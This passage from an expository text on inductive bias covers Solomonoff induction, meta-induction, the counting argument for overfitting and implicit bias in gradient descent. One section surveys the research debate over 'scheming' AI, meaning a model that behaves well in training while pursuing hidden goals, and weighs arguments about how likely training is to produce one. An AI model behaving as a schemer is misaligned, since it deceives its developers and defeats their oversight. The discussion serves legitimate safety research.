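The method averages many predictors. In an example with two predictors, one gives each bit a 50% chance of being 0 and starts with weight 0.999. The other gives each bit a 100% chance of being 0 and starts with weight 0.001. After each bit, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If every bit is 0, the two weights are about equal after ten bits, and the learner gives the next bit about a 75% chance of being 0.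 After twenty bits, that chance is 99.95%.

The usual score is the *log loss*: a predictor that gave the actual bit probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits. A coin-flip guess costs one bit each time, and the "always 0" predictor pays nothing on a string of zeros. The mixture pays less than ten bits in total, however long the string. In general, the extra loss of a mixture compared with one of its members, known as its *regret*, is never more than

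log₂(1/w),

where w is the member's starting weight. The reason is that the mixture gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the member gave it. For a predictor with a 100-bit program, w in Solomonoff's mixture is about 2^−100, so the regret is at most about 100 bits. Spread over a million predictions, that is 0.0001 bits each.

Unlike the Occam bound, this bound holds for every possible sequence and needs no assumption about where the data come from. But it also holds for any other positive weights. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's method succeeds because it gives positive weight to all computable predictors, and that it isn't clear what the preference for short programs adds. Some preference for short programs is unavoidable in a weak sense. At most a million programs can each have a weight of one in a million or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs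 has to give very little weight to almost all the long ones. But it can still rank any finite group of programs in any order, and a particular 10,000-bit program can have the most weight.

### A predictor that nobody can run

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program containing a copy of the predictor could generate it.

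Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because no algorithm can compute it. Finding M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can settle questions of that kind. Solomonoff treated the method as a "gold standard" that practical methods can approximate, for example by giving every program a time limit. Sterkenburg objects that any such approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction also rules out very little, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and time limits.

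The choice of computer is a problem even for the ideal method, because a description that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program could be shorter, and a learner using that language might expect a 1 next, which is a binary version of Goodman's grue problem.

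Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any universal language can run a translator for any other, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. The predictions of any two Solomonoff priors therefore almost surely converge. However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result that, for sequences of any given length, one can distribute the prior probability almost arbitrarily by choosing a suitable universal computer.

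Neth grants for the sake of argument that convergence deals with the language problem and that approximation deals with incomputability, but shows that the two replies conflict. Two priors are sure to converge only if neither gives probability zero to anything to which the other gives positive probability. Solomonoff priors meet this condition. Computable approximations need not, because by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, possibly a different one for each. Two approximations can then disagree forever, and may even move towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. A defender can therefore have a method for which the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, or a method that someone can use, but is not guaranteed both.

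### Betting on whatever has worked

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach suggested that we might justify induction without showing that it is reliable, by showing that it succeeds whenever any method does. According to *In Search for Optimal Methods*, the obstacle was that nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant might succeed where induction fails. Schurz's meta-induction, which judges methods by their track records, handles this case by following the clairvoyant's predictions once they have proved better.

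The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can do much worse than the methods it copies. Suppose the imitator copies method A whenever A and B are tied. If A is wrong and B right in the first round, the imitator switches to B. If B is then wrong and A right, the records are tied again. If this cycle repeats, the imitator is always wrong even though each method is right half the time. Averaging the methods according to their records avoids this, at least for probabilistic predictions, and Sterkenburg notes that the mathematics is of the same kind as for Solomonoff's mixture. With 1,000 methods and equal starting weights, the regret under log loss is at most about ten bits.

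Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, presents the argument in two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction predicts about as well as the best method available. The second uses meta-induction to justify ordinary induction, because ordinary induction has the better record. This appeal to the record isn't circular, since the proof has already given a reason to follow records. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that people keep inventing new methods, so the argument needs a guarantee that still holds as the number of methods grows.

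Even with a fixed list of methods, meta-induction favours simple hypotheses only where methods that favour them have already done better. A forecaster who expects emeralds to stay green and one who expects them to stay grue will have identical records until 2030. If the two start with equal weights, a mixture of them gives green and blue an equal chance for the first emerald examined in 2030.

### Favouring what the learner can reach

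Ebtekar and colleagues combine this idea with Solomonoff's. They argue that a learner needs to compete only with predictors it could have used, so it should favour *accessible* programs, which take few bits to specify given the information the learner already has (its "information vantage point"). Someone who starts with no information can specify *Hamlet* only by giving the full text, or at best a compressed copy. Someone with an internet connection can use a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the phrase "Text of Hamlet".

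In the formal version, the universal computer runs random programs that can read a second tape containing all this background information. A learner with Python on its disk can reach Python through a short pointer, so the tape largely determines the choice of language. The proposal also explains the preference for f(x) = x in the example with nineteen numbers. A short program can select f(x) = x after the single observation f(4) = 4, but a program that selected the rival cubic before seeing all three observations would need to contain about as much information as the observations themselves.

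The main theorem limits how much worse this predictor can do than any rival program. On any data, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the learner's background, plus a small constant. A program that contains 5,000 bits of next year's football results could beat the predictor by about 5,000 bits. Another theorem limits how such a program could be produced. If a 200-bit script generates predictors using the learner's background and any number of random bits, those predictors contain on average no more than about 200 bits of new information about the data. If human engineers are computable processes, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, this limit applies to them too.

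Like Reichenbach, Ebtekar and colleagues aim to show only that no realistic alternative would do much better than the predictor. They acknowledge that their results do not show that the predictor will be accurate, and that the theorem covers log loss, not a count of right and wrong answers. On a sequence built by Putnam's method, a learner that has to name the next bit would be wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

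Neth and Sterkenburg criticised Solomonoff induction in general, before this proposal appeared, but much of their criticism still applies. The new predictor is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and competes with every fast, short one, but a 100-bit program gets only a 2^−100 share of the computing time, which slows it down by a factor of about 10^30. Any learner we could build would need a shortcut, and on Sterkenburg's view the choice of shortcut is another inductive bias that needs its own defence.

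Neth also stresses that long-run results don't guarantee good predictions in the short run, and the new regret bound has the same limitation. Suppose that, for some learner, the program for grue emeralds is 20 bits longer than the one for green emeralds. Both programs fit everything the learner sees before 2030, so it keeps treating green as about a million times more likely. If the first emerald of 2030 is blue, the learner loses about 20 bits on that one prediction and then adapts. This is consistent with the theorem, because 20 bits is a small regret over a long sequence, but the guarantee is not much help to someone who has to act on that particular prediction. A learner who grew up with the word "grue" might also find the grue program shorter, and the same guarantee would hold for that learner.

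### Having a bias and having a reason for it

Justifying a preference for simple hypotheses is a separate problem from showing that trained neural networks have one. A network might favour simple functions because of how its weights map to functions, even if Hume was right that nobody can justify the preference. Even a perfect justification would not show that gradient descent favours simple functions.

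Mingard and colleagues reported that networks with randomly drawn weights tend to compute simple functions, and noted a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the resemblance explains anything. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with a particular compression algorithm, and the important question is which kinds of data suit that particular bias. Keinath-Esmail and Louis, the second of whom worked on those experiments, think a simplicity bias is necessary for doing well on structured data. For them the deeper puzzle is why the data people care about are so simple. Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful that modern networks approximate universal induction, but they too leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to short programs in general, and what it means for the optimisers people use in practice.

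## The counting argument for overfitting and its use in the debate about scheming

Trained neural networks often do well on new data. The count behind the no-free-lunch theorems seems to imply that they almost never should, because almost all functions that fit a training set fail on new data. Belrose and Pope (2024) presented this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* because its conclusion is false, as a parody of a similar argument about AI systems with hidden goals. Much of the long debate that followed was about what to count.

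### Two arguments with the same steps

The target of the parody was *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training to further its own hidden goals. For example, a model whose real goal is to control as many computers as possible might answer every question politely, because its developers would retrain it if it misbehaved. Carlsmith asks which goals are compatible with a high *reward*, the score that this kind of training increases.

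| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward. | A network needs to compute a fairly specific function to generalise. |
| 2 | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward. | An overfitting network can do almost anything on unseen inputs. |
| 3 | So more of the high-reward models are schemers. | So more of the models that fit the data overfit. |
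| 4 | Other things equal, expect SGD to select a schemer. | Other things equal, expect SGD to select a model that overfits. |

Belrose and Pope think the premises on the right are stronger. If they still lead to a false conclusion, the argument's form must be flawed.

Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. On this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to scheme and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't select a schemer. Belrose and Pope parody this too, by replacing "scheming" with "massively overfitting".

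### Four-digit addition

To show how badly the parody fails, Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, which also has about 430 million digits.

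As in the example with nineteen numbers, every answer is equally common at an unseen input, so a typical function that fits the training set gets about 5,000 (0.005%) of the other 99,999,008 problems right. The share of functions that get more than half of them right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but logarithms give a rough estimate of one in 10^185,000,000.

Networks trained to add from examples do generalise to the test problems. Nobody would ever see this if training drew a function uniformly from those that fit. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better, provided that programmers adjust the starting weights and step sizes to the width. Training can also produce the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained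 networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else.

Everyone in the debate agrees that gradient descent is very different from sampling uniformly from the functions that fit the training data, but they disagree about why the counting argument fails.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake in both arguments is the last step, from "more models have this property" to "training will probably produce a model with this property". This step relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice only because people make them so that each face comes up equally often, and only if the six faces are counted as the outcomes. A falling die can have any orientation, and if it were equally likely to come to rest in all of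 them, it would regularly rest on a corner.

The best-known illustration of the problem is Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick both endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
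- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius at right angles there. The sides of the triangle are at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point is less than halfway out. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

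All three calculations are correct, but each spreads probability evenly over something different. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how the chord is drawn. For example, if a person throws darts evenly over the disc and uses each hole as the midpoint of a chord, the answer is 1/4.

The principle of indifference also does badly as a defence of induction. Roger White argued in 2015 that it implies the world is more likely to be friendly to induction than unfriendly. Barnett and Li reply in *Fool Me Once* that, in the cases White focuses on, the principle implies induction is no more accurate than random guessing.

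Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid and that both counting arguments therefore fail. Carlsmith thinks this goes too far, because people also assign equal probabilities in situations that nobody designed. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it would be strange to be confident that a particular resident did it. A critic of the principle should be able to explain why it seems to work in this case and why the same explanation doesn't apply to schemers.

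A more modest conclusion is that a count is informative to the extent that it matches the process that produces the outcome. A May 2026 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, compares counting goals to reading areas off a map. A Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Describing a complicated AI system by its "goal" is also a projection, and it can make some regions look larger and others smaller than they are. The post accepts that counts can be weak evidence, but says they are weaker the less they reflect how developers train these systems.

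### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, objected in the comments that the parody wrongly counts functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and Hubinger said a valid counting argument has to count the programs.

Another reader gave the example of a network with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits, whose contents are treated as a program. A lookup table that stores the training data takes up half a megabyte. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 programs contain the table. A simple rule that fits the same data takes up one kilobyte. That leaves 7,992,000 bits free, which could hold comments that the computer ignores, so 2^7,992,000 programs contain the rule. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber programs with the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000.

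Counting functions instead of programs gives the opposite result. All the programs with the rule compute the same function, because their free bits don't affect the output. The free bits of a table can determine its outputs on new inputs, so the tables may compute as many as 2^4,000,000 different functions.

The same reasoning applies to the addition problems. Storing 992 sums one by one takes about 14,000 bits, not counting the bits needed to record which problem each sum belongs to. A Python function that adds two numbers takes 14 characters, or 112 bits. Among programs, adders therefore outnumber tables by a factor of more than 2^13,000.

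Hubinger makes the point for programs that are infinite strings of random bits, as in Solomonoff induction, where programs that begin with a given n-bit rule make up a fraction 2^−n of the total. If a memorising program needs 2n bits for its core and m more to specify its answers to new inputs, there are 2^m ways to specify those answers. Each makes up only 2^−(2n+m) of the total, so all the memorising programs together make up 2^−2n. With n = 100, programs that begin with the rule are 2^100 times more common than all the memorising programs combined.

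This count still allows some kinds of failure. A program could apply the sensible rule in training and output nonsense everywhere else. It would need only the rule and a check for whether it is in training, since its free bits could supply the nonsense. If the check takes 20 bits, such programs are about a million times rarer than those that always apply the rule. If it takes two bits, they are only four times rarer. The count therefore strongly favours generalisation only when the boundary between training and other inputs takes many bits to describe. It usually does for new addition problems, because the 992 training problems share no obvious feature that the others lack.

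### Whether networks resemble random programs

One commenter gave the problem of induction itself as a reason to expect networks not to overfit. The commenter had once thought that there were many ways to overfit and still score well in training, but after learning more about the problem of induction, came to think that there were many more ways to score well without overfitting. In a follow-up, the commenter credited Hubinger's example with the insight that a simple pattern can be realised in more ways than all its complicated alternatives combined.

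The no-free-lunch theorems, together with the fact that networks do learn, give a good reason to reject the count of functions as a model of gradient descent, but they don't show that a count of programs is the right replacement.

Belrose argued that it isn't. Talking about "more ways" requires a *measure*, a rule for how much each region of the space counts, and there are infinitely many. In Belrose's view, random bit strings have "zero relevance to deep learning". Solomonoff induction ranges over programs of every length and running time, whereas programmers fix a network's structure, size and running time before gradient descent starts. For networks, she recommended studying the functions that randomly drawn starting weights produce. Under weak assumptions, such weights favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little.

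Hubinger replied that his objection didn't depend on Solomonoff induction. He used random programs to show that the count in the parody was bad. He said he would happily count weight settings instead, but that nobody understood them well enough to connect them with something like deception. Belrose thought that a calculation based on the actual distribution of starting weights would no longer be a counting argument, because it wouldn't appeal to indifference.

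Their positions on overfitting are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both reject the uniform count of functions. But Hubinger acknowledged that his count depends on the choice of programming language, and that one should choose a language that would generalise well "given that we know ML generalizes well". This weakens his claim that counting programs predicts generalisation, because a count chosen to match the success of neural networks can't also explain that success. An explanation would have to show, without assuming the result, that weight settings for simple functions are more common or that gradient descent is more likely to reach them.

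### Counting goals

Hubinger thinks a proper count still favours schemers. Suppose an aligned model and a schemer need the same world knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their objective. The simplest aligned objective takes a bits to specify. Any long-term objective takes l bits to set up and b more to specify the outcome. Schemers are more common in total if l is smaller than a, even when a is smaller than l + b, because any setting of the last b bits gives a schemer.

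For example, let a = 50, l = 30 and b = 40. The aligned model then has a share of 2^−50, and any particular schemer has a share of 2^−70, which is about a million times smaller. But there are 2^40 such schemers, so their combined share is 2^−30, about a million times larger than the aligned model's.

The result depends on l being smaller than a, an assumption Hubinger agreed one could contest. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation includes only one objective that gets a high reward without scheming, when many objectives might track the reward almost perfectly. If there were 2^25 of them at 50 bits each, their combined share would be 2^−25, which is 32 times the schemers' share. Hubinger accepted that his model was a simplification.

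Steven Byrnes later explained the idea without algebra, in reply to Zack Davis's review of the post. The short specification "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits are in memory, can produce many different goals, such as "aardvark" and "abacus". "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification. Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" because a short specification leaves more bits free.

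Davis asked what counting hypotheses adds once we weight them by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose. This inference works because every ticket has the same chance of winning. But suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is between about 57% and 63%. Another participant replied that we can still count hypotheses if we multiply each count by its relative probability. Davis thought it was confusing to call every correct probability calculation a counting argument.

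Davis has the stronger argument. In the example with a, l and b, changing the assumed weights reversed the result, and nobody has measured those weights for a real network. Davis also objected to the general claim that developers don't get what they train for, because it would rule out results they get all the time. Language models follow instructions they have never seen, and those trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. In one video-game experiment, varying a few percent of the training levels was enough to correct a wrong goal.

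Byrnes had a different reason for thinking that such successes are weak evidence about schemers. Most wrong functions for addition fail on the first new problem. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, because doing so serves almost any long-term goal. Training therefore can't eliminate goals one by one the way more addition problems eliminate wrong functions. Byrnes limited the point to models that understand their own situation well enough to scheme. Game-playing agents don't, and Byrnes was unsure how well current language models do. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments are negligible evidence about systems that, for other reasons, can't scheme.

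### Whether one failed prediction should count against another

Carlsmith conceded that his reasoning would have given significant weight to overfitting before anyone had evidence about it, but he didn't think this would have been unreasonable. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to give a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that on another day Bob could have gone to any of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this error should change our minds much about the restaurant.

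The reply works against anyone who treats a single failure as proof that counts are worthless. But networks have generalised on a very large number of tasks, which is more like watching Bob pass the cinemas every weekend for years. Someone who had seen this would trust counts less when predicting what Bob does, even without knowing why he avoids the most common option.

Carlsmith is more interested in stronger evidence. If Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, we would have a specific reason to expect him to do it again. The equivalent for networks would be a property that SGD prefers, that explains why networks don't overfit, and that schemers lack. Carlsmith considers the property "behaves similarly in training and in testing", but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. He also considers simplicity, which might favour schemers if their goals can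 be simpler.

The *simplicity argument* for scheming is that a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can give it a very simple one, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a goal that matches what its developers reward. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", then calling schemers simple just repeats that they are likely. In another parody, they argue that an overfitting network is simple because it can output a constant for every input outside the training set. Carlsmith answers that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple at all. The extra complexity needed to check whether an input is in the training set supports his answer.

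That disadvantage could apply to schemers too, since a schemer also has to recognise when it is safe to misbehave. Belrose and Pope argue that a bias towards low-frequency functions disfavours a model that changes its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. They add that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Carlsmith also thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than any benefit from a simpler goal. Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of overfitting. He argues that networks are biased towards simple strategies that account for a lot of data, and that deception might be one of them.

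These are claims about what gradient descent favours, and experiments could in principle settle them. The low-frequency argument is the most specific, but how far it applies here is unclear. A schemer's outputs switch abruptly while its goal stays the same, so a bias towards low frequencies would count against scheming only if the bias acts on outputs. It is also hard to define a small change in the input for a model that reads text, since one word may reveal that a conversation is a test.

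### Where the two arguments differ

Belrose and Pope considered one possible difference. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If a separate "goal slot" drove all of a network's behaviour, this rule might permit counting goals but not behaviours, and the parody would then fail to undermine the scheming argument. They reply that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so a clean goal slot is unlikely. They also describe a hospital planner in which a language model proposes treatment plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the chosen plan might be to clean the operating room forever, which exploits the classifier's errors and isn't a clever plot to avoid lawsuits. The example shows that a scoring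 rule inside a system need not describe what the system does. But it doesn't show that no system will pursue long-term goals, and Belrose said in the comments that they did not mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This difference therefore gives the scheming argument little support unless someone finds a goal slot in a real network.

A more robust difference is that a good score on held-out data can practically rule out overfitting but not scheming. Suppose we give a network ten new addition problems. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit the training set would get all ten right with a probability of about one in 10^43, so a perfect score practically rules it out. The evidence that refuted the overfitting argument consists mainly of scores like these. But a schemer that can add would also get all ten right, because it has no reason to fail. If a schemer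 and an honest model are equally likely to pass, passing doesn't change the odds between them. Tests can still expose a schemer that mistakes a test for real use, and researchers might find signs of scheming in a model's written reasoning or its internal workings.

Counting programs also gives different results in the two cases. Each new addition problem adds at least 14 bits to a lookup table, so memorising programs become rarer as the training set grows. A schemer works out the answers with the same abilities as an honest model, so more problems of the same kind don't make it rarer. It needs extra bits only to plan around its training and recognise opportunities to misbehave. That might take enough bits to make schemers very unlikely, as Belrose and Pope believe, putting the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. But a figure that low needs evidence about how many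 extra bits scheming takes, and the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't provide it.

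## Proofs about which solution gradient descent chooses

Much of the dispute over counting arguments was about which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, but hardly anyone in it could cite a calculation. For some simple models, mathematicians can do that calculation and prove which of the perfectly fitting weight settings training reaches.

### Linear regression

Take a model that predicts a times its first input plus b times its second, and a single training example with input x = (1, 2) and correct output y = 5. The weights (1, 2) fit this example, as do (5, 0) and every other pair with a + 2b = 5. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

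(prediction − 5) · (1, 2).

The gradient is always a multiple of the training input, so gradient descent from (0, 0) only reaches weights of the form (c, 2c). These predict 5c, and only (1, 2) fits the training data. With a step size of 0.1, c rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1.

The weights (1, 2) also have the smallest *norm*, or length, of all the weights that fit. Every fitting pair equals (1, 2) + s·(2, −1) for some number s. Since (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared length of 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. The pair (5, 0) has s = 2 and a squared length of 25.

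On the new input (2, −1), the weights (1, 2) predict 0 and the weights (5, 0) predict 10. Gradient descent ends at weights that predict 0 only because the starting weights also predicted 0. Training adds multiples of (1, 2) to the weights, which never changes the prediction for an input at right angles to (1, 2). As with the fruit prices, different starting weights give a different result. Training from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), and the prediction for the new input is 5 both before and after.

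With more examples, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the same reasoning applies. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) includes a short proof that if gradient descent on a linear model converges to zero loss, it ends at the fitting weights closest to its starting point. Any other fitting weights differ from these by a vector at right angles to every training input, so they are farther from the starting point. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the result also holds for SGD.

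A preference for small norms helps only if the true function has a small norm. If the true weights are (5, 0), training from zero gives the wrong answer for (2, −1) however long it runs. The norm also depends on the units of measurement. Recording the second input in units ten times as large changes the training input to (1, 0.2), and gradient descent from zero then ends at about (4.81, 0.96). The new input (2, −1) becomes (2, −0.1), and the prediction for it is 9.5 instead of 0. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language in much the same way.

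### The size of the starting weights

A network can compute exactly the same linear functions and still have a different bias. In a *diagonal linear network*, each input has its own chain of weights, and the product of the chain multiplies that input. One common two-layer version multiplies each input by u² − v², with a separate u and v for each input. If every u and v starts at the same value, both multipliers start at zero, just like the weights in the last example. The outcome after training on that example with very small steps nevertheless depends on the starting value:

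| Starting value of u and v | Multipliers after training | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | −2.46 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | −2.11 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | −0.19 |
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 0.00 |

The gradient for each u is proportional to u, so larger weights grow faster. The second input is twice the first, so its multiplier grows faster at the beginning. From a small start, this multiplier supplies almost the whole answer before the other has grown noticeably. As the starting value shrinks, the result approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution. From a large start, the result approaches the smallest-norm solution instead.

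Solutions with a small sum of absolute values tend to be *sparse*, meaning that most of their multipliers are near zero. This is useful if the output depends on only a few inputs, but sparsity alone does not identify the right ones. If the true multipliers are (5, 0), training from a small start finds a solution close to (0, 2.5), which is just as sparse but gives nearly all the weight to the wrong input.

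Most proofs about such networks concern *gradient flow*, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend them to ordinary gradient descent and SGD on diagonal networks with any number of layers. They show that training with finite steps ends where gradient flow would have ended from a slightly different starting point. The distance between the two starting points is at most proportional to the largest step size, provided the steps stay below a certain limit. Comparable guarantees in earlier work required exponentially small steps.

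### Filling in a table

In *matrix factorisation*, the learner sees some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 2 followed by a missing entry. If the four entries are the weights and start at zero, the missing entry stays at 0 because the loss doesn't depend on it. If training instead adjusts two matrices whose product is the table, the entries share weights, so learning the known entries also changes the missing one.

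Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each with rows that are all multiples of a single row. The smallest number of patterns needed is the table's *rank*. A standard decomposition gives each pattern a strength, called a *singular value*. The example has rank one if the missing entry is 4, since the bottom row is then twice the top row. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from small weights finds the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. In the example, that table has a missing entry of 1 and a nuclear norm of 4, compared with 5 for the rank-one table.

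Li, Luo and Lyu later disproved the conjecture. They gave theoretical and experimental evidence that training from extremely small weights acts like a greedy procedure that fits the data as well as it can with one pattern and adds another only if necessary. On this table, the procedure stops at rank one and fills in 4.

Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen had already shown in 2020 that gradient flow can fit a table's known entries without minimizing any norm. Their example is a two-by-two table in which the top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0 and the top left entry is missing. The determinant is the top left entry times the bottom right one, minus the product of the other two. With suitably matched starting matrices, a determinant that starts positive stays positive throughout gradient flow. So when the fitted values are 0.99 for the two 1s and 0.01 for the 0, the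 missing entry must be above 98. As the fit improves further, the missing entry grows without limit, and so does every norm of the table. Filling in 0 would have fitted the known entries perfectly with a small norm.

The table gets steadily closer to rank one, so this case fits a tendency towards low rank but not one towards small norms. Vardi cautiously concludes that no norm may be able to express the bias in matrix factorisation, and considers the implications for nonlinear networks unclear. In simple two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, gradient flow on the squared error does not generally minimise the rank of the weight matrices.

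### Smooth functions first

Some very wide networks can fit their data while each weight hardly changes. The output then depends almost linearly on the weights, so the results for linear regression apply, with complicated functions of the input in place of the input itself. This helps explain why networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency that Rahaman and colleagues called *spectral bias* in 2019.

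A typical wide network can produce a slow wave with a smaller change in its weights than a fast wave of the same height. Suppose each wave's height is set by its own weight, and increasing that weight by 1 adds 1 to the height of the slow wave but only 0.1 to the height of the fast wave. If the data cover both waves evenly, each step of gradient descent shrinks the error in a wave by a fraction equal to the step size times the square of that added height. With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks by 10% per step for the slow wave and 0.1% for the fast one. After 100 steps, the error in the slow wave is almost gone, while about 90% of the error in the fast wave remains.

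The preference can persist after training to zero loss if there are too few examples to distinguish the waves. Suppose the only training example is a point where both waves have height 1 and the correct output is 1. Either wave alone would fit, but in the smallest-norm solution the slow wave contributes 0.99 of the answer and the fast wave 0.01. Architectural bias and implicit bias both contribute to this result. The architecture sets the multipliers, much as the choice of units did in the earlier example, and gradient descent tends to stay close to its starting point.

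A preference for slow waves helps networks learn smooth functions but makes it harder to learn functions that alternate rapidly, such as whether a number is odd or even. The nearly linear approximation also leaves out most of how networks learn new features of their inputs, and Vardi thinks this feature learning is crucial to the success of deep learning.

### The widest margin

In classification, the weights can keep growing forever. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the model predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. If we multiply each training input by its label, the weighted sum is positive when the prediction is correct. Call this sum z, and let the loss for each example be e^(−z). If some weights classify every example correctly, the data are *separable*, and scaling those weights up lowers the loss but never brings it to zero. The predicted class depends only on the direction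 of the weights.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data, this direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it converges to the direction of the shortest weight vector for which z is at least 1 on every example.

A training set of three inputs shows why. Multiplied by their labels, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 5). At weights (0, 0), all three count equally in the gradient, so the first step goes in the direction of their sum, (4, 6). By the time the weights reach (2, 2), the loss on the third example is about 1.2 million times smaller than on either of the others, so that example has far less effect on the gradient. The first two examples, which are nearest the boundary, therefore determine the final direction, (1, 1).

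Gradient descent converges to this limit from any starting point, but it can do so very slowly. The distance to the limit typically shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the distance left after 10,000 steps takes 100 million steps in total. Vardi's survey cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that a classifier can generalise well much earlier, because it already has a wide enough margin on most of the data.

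Margins matter because some bounds on test error depend on the width of the margin and not on the number of weights. This explains how a linear classifier with more weights than examples can still do well. But the convergence theorem holds whether or not the labels are correct. If the labels are random but the data are still separable, gradient descent also finds the widest margin available, even though the labels have no pattern that would carry over to new examples.

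For nonlinear networks, the guarantee is weaker. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the loss is low enough, gradient flow converges in direction to a point that satisfies certain necessary conditions for a maximum margin. That point may not have the largest margin even among nearby points. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their bias as poorly understood.

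### Changing the optimiser

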